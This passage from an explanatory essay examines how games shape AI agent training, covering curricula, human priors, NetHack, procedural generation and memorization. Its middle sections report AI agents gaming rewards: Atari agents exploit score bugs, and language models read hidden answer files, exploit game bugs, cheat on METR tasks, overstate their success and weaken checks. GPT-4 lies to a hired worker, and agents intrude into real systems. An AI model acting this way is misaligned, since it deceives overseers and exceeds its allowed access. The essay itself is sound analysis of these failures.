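| Open corridor | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Locked door with a key nearby | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Exit behind a solid wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Choosing the level with the lowest return would select the walled-off exit, where there is nothing to learn, whereas a rule that chooses the level with the highest regret selects the locked door. If practice raises the agent's return on that level to 9.5, the regret there falls to 0.5 and the rule chooses the corridor next. The order of levels depends on what this agent can still improve, and no human tester has to judge it.

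The best achievable return is usually unknown, so practical methods estimate it. PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a second agent alongside the first and treats the difference between their returns as the regret. A third program designs the levels and earns reward when that difference is large, so it learns to build levels that the second agent can solve and the first cannot.

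Prioritized Level Replay, from Jiang and colleagues in 2021, records the levels an agent has played. It more often replays those where the agent's predictions of future reward were furthest off, which suggests that the agent still has something to learn there. ACCEL, from Parker-Holder and colleagues in 2022, makes small changes to levels with high estimated regret and keeps the new versions whose estimated regret is also high. Through these changes, a maze can start as an empty room and gradually fill with walls.

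Choosing levels by their exact regret would not always make difficulty rise gradually. Suppose someone cuts a long, winding passage through the wall in the third level, so that the best return becomes 10 while the agent still gets 0. The regret is now 10, the highest of the three, even if the agent has no realistic chance of finding the way through. PAIRED would probably skip this level at first, because its second agent would fail too and the estimated regret would be zero. The error in PAIRED's estimate therefore helps keep training on levels the agent can learn to solve.

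### Easy for whom?

A level may feel easy to a person largely because of how it looks. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) changed the appearance of a small platform game but kept its layout, rewards and shortest solution the same. The player had to collect a key and reach a door without falling onto spikes or touching an enemy. Nobody told the players the goal. A different group of 120 people played each version.

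| What the researchers changed | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes |
| Plain blocks replaced the objects and ladders | 4.3 minutes |
| Background textures disguised platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Misleading pictures replaced the objects, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes |
| Background textures, and every platform and ladder looked different | 7.6 minutes |
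| Plain blocks, hidden among many decoys | 7.7 minutes |
| All the visual cues about objects disappeared | 20 minutes |

In the last version, people took about 11 times as long as in the original and died 40 times on average, up from 3.3. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay. In the original game, people could work out what to do by recognizing the objects. Nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but only 42 of the 120 players did so when the key and door were both plain blocks.

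The researchers then tried similar changes on a learning agent that started with no knowledge of the world and got a bonus for curiosity. Hiding what the objects were, where they were, or which surfaces could support the player did not significantly affect how fast it learned. The only change that slowed it was making similar things look different, which nearly doubled the number of steps it needed. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the agent's convolutional network, which applies the same visual filters across the whole image and so tends to treat similar patterns alike.

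The agent got little help from human cues, but it still learned much more slowly than people did. In a preliminary experiment, people needed about 3,000 key presses to finish a simple game and 6,500 after the researchers disguised it, while the agent needed around 4 million for either version. The full game was too hard for the agent, so it played a smaller one, which weakens the comparison. Each of the agent's results is also an average over five successful runs, which could easily miss a modest effect.

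Still, the experiment suggests that difficulty depends on the player as well as the level. People took 20 minutes to finish a game that had previously taken two, even though the solution had not changed. A designer might put a skull on a dangerous door to make a level easier, but that doesn't help an agent that has never learned what skulls mean. An easy tutorial that relies on players recognizing a key has the same problem. Levels where random actions can earn rewards, like the early worlds in Avalon, can help such an agent.

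A language model, by contrast, may benefit from the same conventions as a person, because it has been trained on a great deal of human writing in which keys open doors and skulls mean danger. Dubey and colleagues did not test a language model. If the conventions do help, a language model will look better at exploring in a conventional game than in one with unfamiliar symbols.

*ARC-AGI-3* bans letters, numbers, pictures of recognizable things and conventions such as green for "go" to remove this advantage. It keeps more basic assumptions, including that objects persist and that some pursue goals. People depend heavily on these assumptions. In the 2018 experiment, hiding which blocks were objects slowed players more than hiding what the objects meant. So even games with no cultural symbols are built around human expectations.

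Human conventions can also mislead a player. Dubey and colleagues made a simple game with a robot, a princess and some rewards hidden in empty space. All 30 people who played assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. A language model might make the same mistake, and testing it only on games that follow the usual conventions would never reveal this.

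### NetHack, where death is final

NetHack was also made for people, but its designers did little to protect beginners. Winning means getting through more than 50 levels, and a player who dies has to start over in a new dungeon. Mastering the game can take people years even with online help, according to *NetHack Learning Environment*, a guide from BALROG, a project that tests language models on games. NetHack would fail ARC-AGI-3's playtest. It differs from gentler games in many other ways, so agents' results on it can't isolate the effect of the difficulty curve, but they do show how agents cope with a game that wasn't designed to help beginners succeed.

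Agents trained from scratch struggle in NetHack because rewards are rare and games are very long. A huge amount of practice can partly make up for this. In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) trained an agent from scratch in Craftax, another difficult dungeon game, and it reached 71% of the maximum possible return after 20 billion steps. A person making four moves a second without rest would need about 158 years to play that much.

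Language models start out knowing a lot about NetHack, but until recently they played it badly. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) suggest that one reason is having to play through the game's basic commands. They gave GPT-5 either those commands, such as single steps and kicks, or 78 ready-made skills written in code, such as exploring a level or fighting a nearby monster. It reached the fourth dungeon level in 3% of games with the basic commands and in 84% with the skills. Across 14 models, the skills raised the average deepest level from 1.19 to 2.88 and cut the cost per game by 86%.

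The code handled routine work that most people would barely notice, such as walking to an unexplored part of the map, but the model still had to select which skill to use and when. NetHack's designers presumably didn't think of crossing a room as a challenge, but it was a large part of the difficulty for these models. They had learned the human conventions that the agent in the platform game lacked, but had trouble with basic movement.

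The skills also helped two smaller models learn from experience. Over the same number of training updates, their average depth improved 7.2 times as much with skills as with basic commands. This may be partly because a single skill can carry out many moves, so the agents with skills saw more of the game per decision. But even with skills, the 14 models averaged only 2% on BALROG's progress measure, which uses records of human games to estimate a player's chance of going on to win, given the deepest level and the experience they have reached.

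Another way to make the game more forgiving is to let an agent learn from its deaths. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a complete log of everything they had seen and done, which they could search with code. Each agent played five games in a row and kept its log throughout. The log made only a modest difference in the first game. Over all five, GPT-5.6's best game in each series averaged 24.5% on the progress measure with the log, compared with 13.5% without it. For the model Kimi, the figures were 11.3% and 5.1%.

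Luck does not explain the difference between the agents with the log and those without it, since for both groups the best of five games will usually beat the first by luck alone. It is less clear what the agents learned from the log. All five games in a series used the same random seed, which determines how the dungeon is generated, so some of the gain may have come from remembering a particular dungeon, which would not help in a new one.

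On September 21, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. Kenny (2026), who reports the win in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, believes it is the first recorded win by a language model agent. Astra built its entire harness itself, including code to handle the tedious parts and files for its notes. The harness probably mattered a great deal, because the same model's best of five games on BALROG's leaderboard, where agents have no tools and see only the last 16 observations, had reached only 20.61%.

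Astra won one of its three attempts, which is too few to show how reliably it can play. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) describes the wins so far by AI agents and hand-written bots as narrow, relying on lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly characters. Astra played one such character, a dwarven Valkyrie. The paper also reports that Antithesis, search software from the authors' own company, finds a winning path within five minutes in nearly 80% of dungeons. But searching for a winning path is a different task from playing a single game in which every mistake is permanent.

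Astra's win shows that a language model can get through a long game whose difficulty doesn't rise gradually. It did have other help, since Kenny let it consult outside information, including the game's source code. Dedicated human players often read the code too, as Ryan and colleagues point out, so this was hardly cheating. But players have spent almost 40 years recording what killed them, and a model that has learned from their advice does not start NetHack with as little knowledge as a newcomer. An equally harsh game that nobody had written about would be a much better test of whether a model can learn without an easy start.

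## Limits on what a player can break

Death in NetHack is permanent, so a careless player can lose a character and perhaps weeks of progress, but the program, the computer it runs on and everyone else's games are unharmed. Most games similarly confine the damage a player can do to the game itself. An agent trained in a game may therefore behave well more because of these limits than because of anything it has learned.

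### What the engine settles in advance

The game engine, the program that applies the rules and draws the screen, sets several things before the agent acts. In real work, these are often undecided.

| | In an Atari game | At work on a company's computers |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 18 joystick actions | Any command the agent's account can run |
| Score | The agent can raise it only by playing | The agent may be able to edit the tests that check its work |
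| Failure | A reset restores the starting position | A deleted file may be gone for good |
| Reach | Nothing outside the game changes | Messages and code reach other people |

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used a typical Atari setup. Their agent received four recent screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and converted to grayscale, and chose a joystick movement, which the software usually repeated for four frames. It could not open a file, send a message or change the program that kept the score.

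To misbehave, an agent has to find a way to do it and then take it. Let f be the share of runs in which an agent finds a shortcut that its designers would object to, and t the share of those runs in which it uses the shortcut. Then

observed rate of misconduct = f × t

If a game has no shortcuts, the observed rate of shortcut use is zero regardless of the agent's tendency to take them, so an agent that would use every shortcut has the same record as one that would refuse them all.

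Low rates can mislead for the same reason. An agent that finds a shortcut in 5% of runs and always uses it has the same 5% rate as an agent that finds one in every run but uses it in only 5% of them. If both became perfect at finding shortcuts but nothing else changed, the first agent's rate would rise to 100% and the second's would stay at 5%.

Resets cause a different problem by changing which behavior earns the most reward. Suppose a careful route always earns 8 points, while a risky route earns 10 but fails one time in ten, earning nothing. The risky route averages 0.9 × 10 = 9 points, so training favors it. If each failure also did lasting damage worth 100 points, the average would fall to 9 − 10 = −1. An agent trained only with resets has no reason to learn to be careful.

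Limits on what an agent can break become misleading when people treat good behavior inside them as evidence of how the agent would behave without them. The limits themselves can be fine, because an agent that always works inside them may not need any restraint of its own.

### A million points from a bug

The limits also sometimes fail. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained agents on eight Atari games with an evolution strategy. In each round, their software made 798 copies of a neural network with small random changes, played one game with each copy, and moved the network toward a weighted average of the 50 best.

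One of the games was Q\*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and avoids enemies. The researchers describe two odd strategies. In one, the agent collected some points and then stopped trying to finish the level. It waited until an enemy was right beside it and jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed. The kill earned enough points for an extra life, which replaced the one the agent had just lost, so it repeated the move over and over. The rules allow this, but it is only worth doing because Q\*bert penalizes death so lightly.

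In the other, the agent finished the first level and then hopped around in what looked like a random pattern. The platforms started to blink, the game did not move on to the second level, and the score rose to nearly a million before time ran out. The researchers didn't know why. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) reports that the previous best score was around 24,000 and that the agent could apparently have gone on collecting points forever.

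The policy failed to trigger the bug in 22 of 30 test games and scored low in those games. Its average was 263,242 points, about 16 times that of the next best of the three training runs, but this average is not typical of either its good games or its bad ones.

The agent made ordinary joystick movements and the game's code added the points, so the agent never edited the score itself. A rule that players can't change the score is only as reliable as the program that keeps it. The human players who tested Q\*bert presumably had little reason to hop around at random after finishing a level.

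### Other leaks

Dharna and colleagues collect several cases in which an agent earned its reward through a weakness in the environment. One comes from the same StarCraft II battles in which agents let enemy shields recharge. In early experiments without the extra rewards for damage, the agents learned to run out of the area where the researchers' software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over and fought quite well for them. Because the results kept improving, the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight, and they found out otherwise only by watching the battles. They then changed the boundary so that the built-in player could not take over.

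Similarly, when Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network that imitated the shooting game Doom, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from ever firing or made their fireballs fizzle out. These tricks do not work in Doom itself. A normal player sees only the screen, but this agent could also access the imitation's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to access to the game engine's memory. Agents in a hide-and-seek simulation also exploited flaws in its physics.

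Simulations of a walking robot usually reset as soon as its torso drops below a certain height, which saves computing time and makes learning easier. When Batra and colleagues deliberately removed this limit, the robot fell over at once and learned to push itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost always off the ground. The researchers had asked for as many different gaits as possible, so this hardly counts as cheating. But it suggests that agents trained under the usual rule may stay upright only because the simulation resets when they fall.

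Physical experiments have no game engine to block outside influences. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would produce a steady electrical rhythm, but withheld the capacitors that such a circuit normally needs. One design scored almost perfectly by acting as a radio, picking up and amplifying signals from nearby computers.

People can become part of the environment too. In a safety test, GPT-4 hired an online worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. A researcher had suggested hiring someone and relayed the messages, so the model was far from acting independently, but it came up with the lie itself.

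### Text games with a file system attached

Anecdotes like these can't show how often agents take a shortcut when they have one. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* by loosening the limits on 21 text games, including Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship. They gave language model agents a simulated file system alongside each game, with commands for listing, reading and moving files (and writing them, in two-player games). They planted shortcuts in the file system, and their software automatically recorded whenever an agent used one.

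Twelve models each played five series of three games in each setting. A series counted as a hack if the agent used a planted shortcut at least once.

| Planted shortcut | What counted as a hack | Average rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden solution | Reading a file that contained the answer | 12.7% | 0–56.3% |
| Bug in the game's code | Making a move that exploited the bug | 34.8% | 8–50% |
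| Opponent's instructions | Reading them | 17.5% | 0–60% |
| Opponent's incoming messages | Adding text to them | 3.8% | 0–31.4% |

Across the four shortcuts, an average of 17.2% of series were hacked. A hacked series could contain one to three hacked games, so between about 6% and 17% of individual games were hacked.

These results meet the test for a misleading feature. A file system doesn't make a Sudoku harder, so added difficulty cannot explain the hacks, and without the planted files and bugs, all 12 models would have had no recorded hacks. Avoiding one shortcut did not reliably mean avoiding the others. OpenAI's o3 never touched its opponent's instructions or messages, but it read hidden solutions in 29.1% of series and exploited bugs in 35%. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution but exploited bugs in 28%. The samples are small, with each model's rate for bugs based on only 25 series,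 so modest differences between models mean little.

It is debatable how bad some of this behavior was. In single-player games, the agent was told that it had access to the user's files, but not which ones were off limits. A person might reasonably open a few. Adding messages to an opponent's view of the game is much harder to excuse, but it was also the rarest hack, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was responsible for most of it.

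Roth and colleagues also made three puzzles harder in steps for five of the models, for example by cutting the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two. For most models and puzzles, hacking increased as the difficulty did. Games made for people may therefore discourage cheating simply because their designers make sure players can win.

All five models also hacked less when told to follow the rules, and less still when told not to exploit bugs or shortcuts, but even a complete ban did not stop them. Pressure to win made little difference. When the researchers told some agents that another model would replace them if they lost, Claude and Gemini hacked less.

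### Cheating or looking around?

Roth and colleagues offer two reasons to think that many of the hacks were deliberate, rather than cases of an agent opening a file out of curiosity or a weak player triggering a bug by accident. One is the reasoning the models wrote down before they moved. In the Tower of Hanoi, where a larger disk may never go on top of a smaller one, o3 wrote, "I can cheat by making direct moves, ignoring the rules temporarily." In a game of Wordle, Gemini noticed that the program filled in short guesses with letters from the secret word. It decided that using this would break the rules and went back to guessing properly, but it also looked into where the program stored the word.

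The other reason is that the agents repeated the hack. The researchers had three models play series of ten Wordle games with a hidden solution and kept everything from earlier games in the agents' memory. The agents often needed several games to find the file, but after using it once they almost always used it again. Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive", which overstates the evidence. An agent that has found the file knows where it is, so the next hack takes less effort. Series that contain one hack are also more likely to come from models that hack often. The repetition is good evidence that the agents meant to use the file, but weaker evidence that they understood it was off limits.

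The automatic detector cannot show whether a hack was deliberate, because it records one as soon as the agent opens a file containing a hidden solution. The agent's explicit reasoning is more convincing, but a few selected passages don't show what share of the hacks were deliberate.

Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues had tried something similar with chess in 2025, and some of the language models they tested interfered with the game instead of playing it. Roth and colleagues point out that this study used a language model to evaluate what the agents had done, and that such evaluations can be wrong. Planted shortcuts avoid that problem, but they detect only the kinds of cheating the researchers thought of.

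### Software and research tasks

Agents that write software have even fewer limits. They can usually run programs and edit files, and they are often scored by tests stored on the same computer.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that o3 had gamed its evaluation in 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR also tried different instructions. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reprints the results.

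| Addition to the instructions | Share of runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

All five figures are multiples of five, which is consistent with 20 runs per instruction. If so, 70% and 80% differ by only two runs, too few to conclude that asking for intended methods makes cheating worse. Still, none of these requests came close to stopping the cheating.

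More recent figures are no better. Rogero reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. The coding company Cursor used a model to audit 731 attempts by the newer Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a set of software tasks. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where the agent had looked up a known solution instead of working one out.

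The studies behind the 17% figure for text games and the 80% figure for MirrorCode count different things, and researchers often publish figures for the tasks where they noticed a problem. The difference between the two figures therefore does not show the effect of looser limits.

Cheating also makes it hard to measure an agent's capability. METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted it as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR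 does not consider any of these estimates robust.

In this case, a decision about how to treat cheating changed the apparent task length by a factor of more than 20. Researchers rarely face this question with Atari scores because they can usually assume that the agent played the game, but the Q\*bert case shows that they should still check.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which draws on its own tests and incidents shared by AI companies, concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely overstepped their limits or acted deceptively to finish the task or appear to. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. Agents also misbehave in ordinary use. Rogero cites an analysis by the research organization Transluce in which nearly 2% of real coding sessions contained severe cases of agents overstating their success or weakening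 the checks on their work.

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents entered real systems outside their tests. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the evaluation scored them. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude models, told by their testers that they were in a simulation, had discounted evidence to the contrary and entered real outside systems during tests.

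### More capable agents, different instructions

These agents differ from the ones that played Atari in more than their looser limits. The Q\*bert policy was a network with 1.7 million parameters that could not read instructions, while GPT-5.6 Sol can write long programs and plan around obstacles. Its cheating might reflect its abilities, or how its testers worded the task, more than its freedom to act.

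There is good evidence that the amount of specification gaming depends partly on the agent. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning aimed at improving reasoning substantially increased specification gaming, and that models exploited their tasks more when they put more effort into reasoning. It is less clear that general capability is responsible. Of the studies Rogero reviews, two found that more capable models generally cheat more, each with one model family as an exception, and a third found the opposite. An agent also doesn't need much capability to exploit a bug, as the Q\*bert example shows.

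Instructions matter too, since prohibitions reduced hacking in all five models that Roth and colleagues studied. To isolate the effect of limits, researchers need to keep the model and its instructions the same and change only what the model can reach. Roth and colleagues came close to this in another experiment, which used Wordle. They made the solution file progressively less accessible, from leaving it in the agent's home folder to encrypting it and burying it among decoys, and ran each model 30 times at each level. Hacking by Claude, GPT-5-Codex and Gemini fell steadily as the file became harder to reach.

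The other two models, Qwen and Kimi, opened the file every time at the easiest level and never at any other. The instructions at the easiest level gave the file's location, which an agent could easily take as an invitation to open it. At the next level, the file was still in the home folder, but the agent had to list the folder's contents to find it. A researcher who tested only the harder levels would have seen no misbehavior from either model. That result is weak evidence that they would have refused the answer if they had come across it.

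The objection is therefore right that we can't attribute the whole difference between Atari agents and modern coding agents to looser limits. But the same models behaved differently in the same game when their access changed, so capability and wording can't be the whole explanation either.

These experiments tested finished models, so they show how limits can hide a tendency to cheat, but not whether training inside limits causes it. Such training might even help prevent it. Rogero points out that successful cheating during training reinforces cheating, and a well-sealed game offers few chances to cheat. Anthropic found that models that learned to game their rewards also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Telling the models during training that gaming rewards was acceptable reduced the spread to other bad behavior, although the method has known gaps and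 researchers don't fully understand why it works.

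## Fixed levels, generated levels and memorization

Building levels by hand takes time, so most human-designed games have a limited number of levels that stay the same from one play to the next. An agent that trains on those levels for millions of frames may learn what to do at each point in them but very little about how to play the game in general. Its score can look the same either way until it is tested on a new level.

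Procedural generation, in which an algorithm builds levels from random seeds, can supply as many new levels as researchers want. But switching to generated levels both gives the agent more variety and removes human design. If agents then look less capable, the reason could be that their old levels were fixed or that people had designed them. Fixed tests are common outside games too, so if fixed levels are the cause, the problem would not be specific to games.

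### Playing without looking

The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness. In the original Arcade Learning Environment, each game started in the same state, and the same sequence of actions always led to the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes a program called the Brute that exploits this. It records the sequences it has tried, replays the best one, and occasionally tries a random action in case that leads to a better result, all without having to interpret what is on the screen. In an earlier evaluation, it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

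Machado and colleagues recommended sticky actions to catch this kind of memorization. At every time step, the software has a 0.25 probability of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out its new choice. A memorized sequence that switches actions 20 times has a 0.75²⁰ chance, or about 0.3%, of playing out exactly as planned. An agent that reacts to the screen can correct for an unwanted repeat on its next move.

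| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |

Without randomness, the Brute would have ranked well above DQN in both Asterix and Space Invaders. Sticky actions barely affected DQN, so they can't have made the games much harder. The Brute's scores must have fallen mainly because it relies on exact repetition.

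Some researchers had instead varied the starting position, for example by having the agent do nothing for a random number of frames. Machado and colleagues point out that everything after the start remains predictable, so an agent can still trigger a bug with a perfectly timed sequence of actions. They say this is possible in Q\*bert.

### Memorizing places

DQN's steady scores might suggest that neural networks don't have this problem. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that they can memorize in a different way. Their agents moved around small mazes, collecting objects that earned reward and avoiding ones that cost it. The most an agent could earn in any maze was 2.1. The researchers trained agents on between 10 and 10,000 mazes and then tested them on new ones. These are the results for the simplest type of maze, averaged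 over the best three agents with convolutional networks:

| Number of training mazes | Reward on training mazes | Reward on new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

All four groups had perfect training scores, although one of them had learned almost nothing it could use elsewhere.

The researchers tested how much a network could memorize by making the rewards arbitrary. In each training maze, each object's reward had a 50% chance of being reversed, so an object that earned points in one maze could lose points in the next. An agent could do well only by remembering the particular maze. Agents earned 2.0 of the possible 2.1 in training with 1,000 of these mazes, and 1.2 with 10,000. A network with that capacity could easily memorize a game with a few dozen hand-made levels.

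Sticky actions did not expose the problem. When Zhang and colleagues added them to the training mazes, agents that failed on new mazes kept their high scores. A repeated move might take an agent a step or two off its route, but the agent still recognized the maze and found a sensible way back. These agents had memorized places and what to do in them, rather than a list of moves like the Brute. DQN's steady scores therefore show that it was responding to the screen, but not that it could have handled a different level.

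### Sixteen games with a supply of new levels

OpenAI designed Procgen to make this kind of memorization visible. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced its 16 Atari-style games, each with its own level generator. The generator uses a number, called a seed, to choose the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects and enemies appear. Researchers train agents on levels from a limited set of seeds and test them on levels from other seeds to measure the generalization gap.

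Cobbe and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game, agents with small training sets did much better on those levels than on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, agents with more training levels also eventually scored higher on the training levels. This would be odd if the agents were only memorizing, because 100 levels should be easier to memorize than 10,000. The researchers think that the larger sets acted as an informal curriculum, and that what an agent learned on some levels helped it with others.

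They also imitated a conventional game. Every episode began on the same level, the agent advanced only by finishing a level, and any failure ended the episode. Agents got good at the first several levels in most games but rarely went past the 20th. Tests on levels in a random sequence then showed that the agents had learned "almost nothing" about the game's levels in general.

In this experiment, the same generator made the training and test levels, and no designer laid out the fixed sequence. Human level design therefore can't explain why the agents seemed so much better than they were.

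The training method matters as well as the number of levels. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) reports on a competition that used Procgen's 16 games and four secret ones. Each entry trained for 8 million steps per game, once with 200 levels and once with no limit. On a scale from about 0 to 1, the organizers' baseline scored 0.20 with 200 levels and 0.37 with no limit, while the winner scored 0.61 and 0.77.

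Unlimited levels improved both the winner and the baseline by about the same amount, but the winner did better with 200 levels than the baseline did with unlimited levels. The winning method included randomly shifting the images during training, which gives an agent more variety without new levels. The baseline may also have been a slow learner, since it reached only 0.37 even with unlimited levels.

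### Three tests in a tower

New levels can differ from old ones in layout, appearance or both. To separate the two kinds of change, *Obstacle Tower* (Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) tested people and agents in a 3D game where the player climbs a tower by finding keys, solving puzzles and avoiding hazards. They played a single fixed tower, towers with new layouts, and towers with both new layouts and a visual style absent from training. The best agents used Rainbow, a descendant of DQN.

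| Test | People | Rainbow, trained on one tower | Rainbow, trained on 100 towers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed tower | 15.2 floors | 7.0 | 4.8 |
| New layouts | 15.6 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| New layouts and new style | 9.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The agent trained on a single tower looked better than the agent trained on 100 towers until the layout changed. Locked doors first appear on the fifth floor, and the researchers suspect the single-tower agent got past them by memorizing the way to the key. Training on 100 towers helped with new layouts but hardly at all with the new style, because those towers varied mostly in layout and used only two styles.

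People practiced for only five minutes, while the agents trained for 20 million steps. New layouts didn't hurt the people's performance, but the new style seemed to. Juliani and colleagues describe their performance with the new style as slightly worse, but it was almost 40% lower. The exact size of the drop is unreliable because there were only 15 participants, all employees of the game's developer, Unity. Still, the drop suggests that some loss is normal when a game looks different, and that memorization doesn't fully explain the agents' loss of about three-quarters or more.

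### When generated levels help with human-made ones

An agent that does well on new generated levels may still have learned patterns specific to the generator. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues tested this in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), using four arcade games with five human-made levels each. They wrote a level generator for each game, with a difficulty setting from 0 to 1.

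In Zelda, where the player has to find a key and reach a door, agents trained on one human-made level averaged 6.97 out of 8 on that level but did worse than random play on three of the other four. Agents trained on generated levels at full difficulty generalized much better, averaging 4.38 out of 6.87 on new levels of the same kind.

The researchers also tried starting with easy levels and adjusting the difficulty after each win or loss, much as Avalon's curriculum does. In Frogs, a version of Frogger, agents trained this way won 57% of the hardest levels, while agents that started at full difficulty never won. The method helped slightly in Zelda but made results worse in Boulderdash and Solarfox, because the agents didn't win often enough to reach the hardest levels. In Boulderdash they got stuck at a difficulty of about 0.2, so they never practiced on levels like those in the test.

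Dividing the better method's average score in each game by the highest possible score gives a rough idea of how well skill carried over to the human-made levels.

| Game | Better training method | New generated levels at full difficulty | Human-made levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | Full difficulty throughout | 63% | 62% |
| Zelda | Gradual increase | 62% | 27% |
| Boulderdash | Full difficulty throughout | 28% | 14% |
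| Frogs | Gradual increase | 57% | 0% |

Random play would earn no more than 12% in any of these cases. The Solarfox result comes from a single training run, so it could be due to luck.

The results depended on what the generators could produce. In Boulderdash, the generated levels looked like irregular caves, and when the researchers mapped levels by similarity, all five human-made levels were far from the generated ones. In Frogs, one human-made level has a river on the player's starting row, a layout the generator never produced. The other four resembled some of the generated levels, but the agents failed on those four too, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

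Agents trained on four human-made Zelda levels averaged 1.91 on the fifth. Agents trained for just as long on an almost endless supply of generated levels, with difficulty increasing gradually, averaged 0.96 there. Neither group did well on that level, but the four human-made levels were better preparation for it than a huge number of generated ones. On hard generated levels, the agents trained on generated levels did better, averaging 4.28 compared with 2.37.

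The choice of training levels can matter even when there are only a few. *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing* (Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana, 2020) describes a competition in which agents practiced on two human-made levels per game and were tested on three hidden ones. The best entrants did no better than random play. In the paper's own experiments with Zelda, agents trained on the first two levels never won, apparently because those levels introduced too many types of enemy at once. Agents learned to win consistently when they trained on the first and fourth levels instead.

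### Who designs a generated level?

Procedurally generated games are also partly human-designed, because people write the generators. Justesen and colleagues based their generators on an analysis of the human-made levels. In Obstacle Tower, rooms come from hand-made templates, people chose the visual styles, and the researchers set a reward of 0.1 points for opening a door or picking up a key. Floors also get more complex as the player climbs.

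Procgen's designers did much of what a game studio does. They tried to make every level possible to finish, and believe that more than 99% are. They adjusted the difficulty so that standard algorithms would make good progress in 200 million steps, and kept the need for memory and exploration low. They tuned the games by watching algorithms play, whereas ARC-AGI-3's designers watched people. A game with generated levels can therefore still award points often, have a comfortable difficulty and strictly limit what a player can break.

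What varies between levels is more informative than whether the levels are fixed or generated. During training, an agent can safely rely on anything that never changes. A generator varies only what its programmers chose to vary, which is why CoinRun's agents could train on generated levels and still learn to run right instead of going to the coin.

### Easier games, lower scores

Atari agents now usually train with sticky actions, but they still play the same game in training and testing. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, who also ran the experiment with the motionless Pong opponent, looked for habits that this setup does not reveal. The games' code is not public, so they changed the games by overwriting values in the console's memory during play. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, they stopped the cars. In Kangaroo, they removed the monkeys and falling coconuts. In Frostbite, they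 lined up the drifting blocks of ice and held them still. Other changes affected only colors, or moved the shields in Space Invaders by one to three pixels.

The researchers tested ten kinds of agent on 17 games and about 30 alterations of those games. Six worked directly from the screen: DQN, three of its descendants (M-DQN, C51 and i-DQN), PPO and IMPALA. The other four had some help identifying the objects on the screen. The researchers normalized scores against those of a human expert.

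| Agent | Drop after the alterations |
|---|---|
| DQN | 1.3 |
| DQN's three descendants | 1.0 to 1.4 |
| PPO | 1.2 |
| IMPALA | 0.5 |
| Three object-based agents with neural networks | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| SCoBots, which use objects and decision trees | 0.2 |

These figures leave out the best and worst quarters of the results, so a few extreme games can't account for them. They do depend on an agent's original score, since a low score can't fall as far. IMPALA's average stayed above the expert level even after the alterations.

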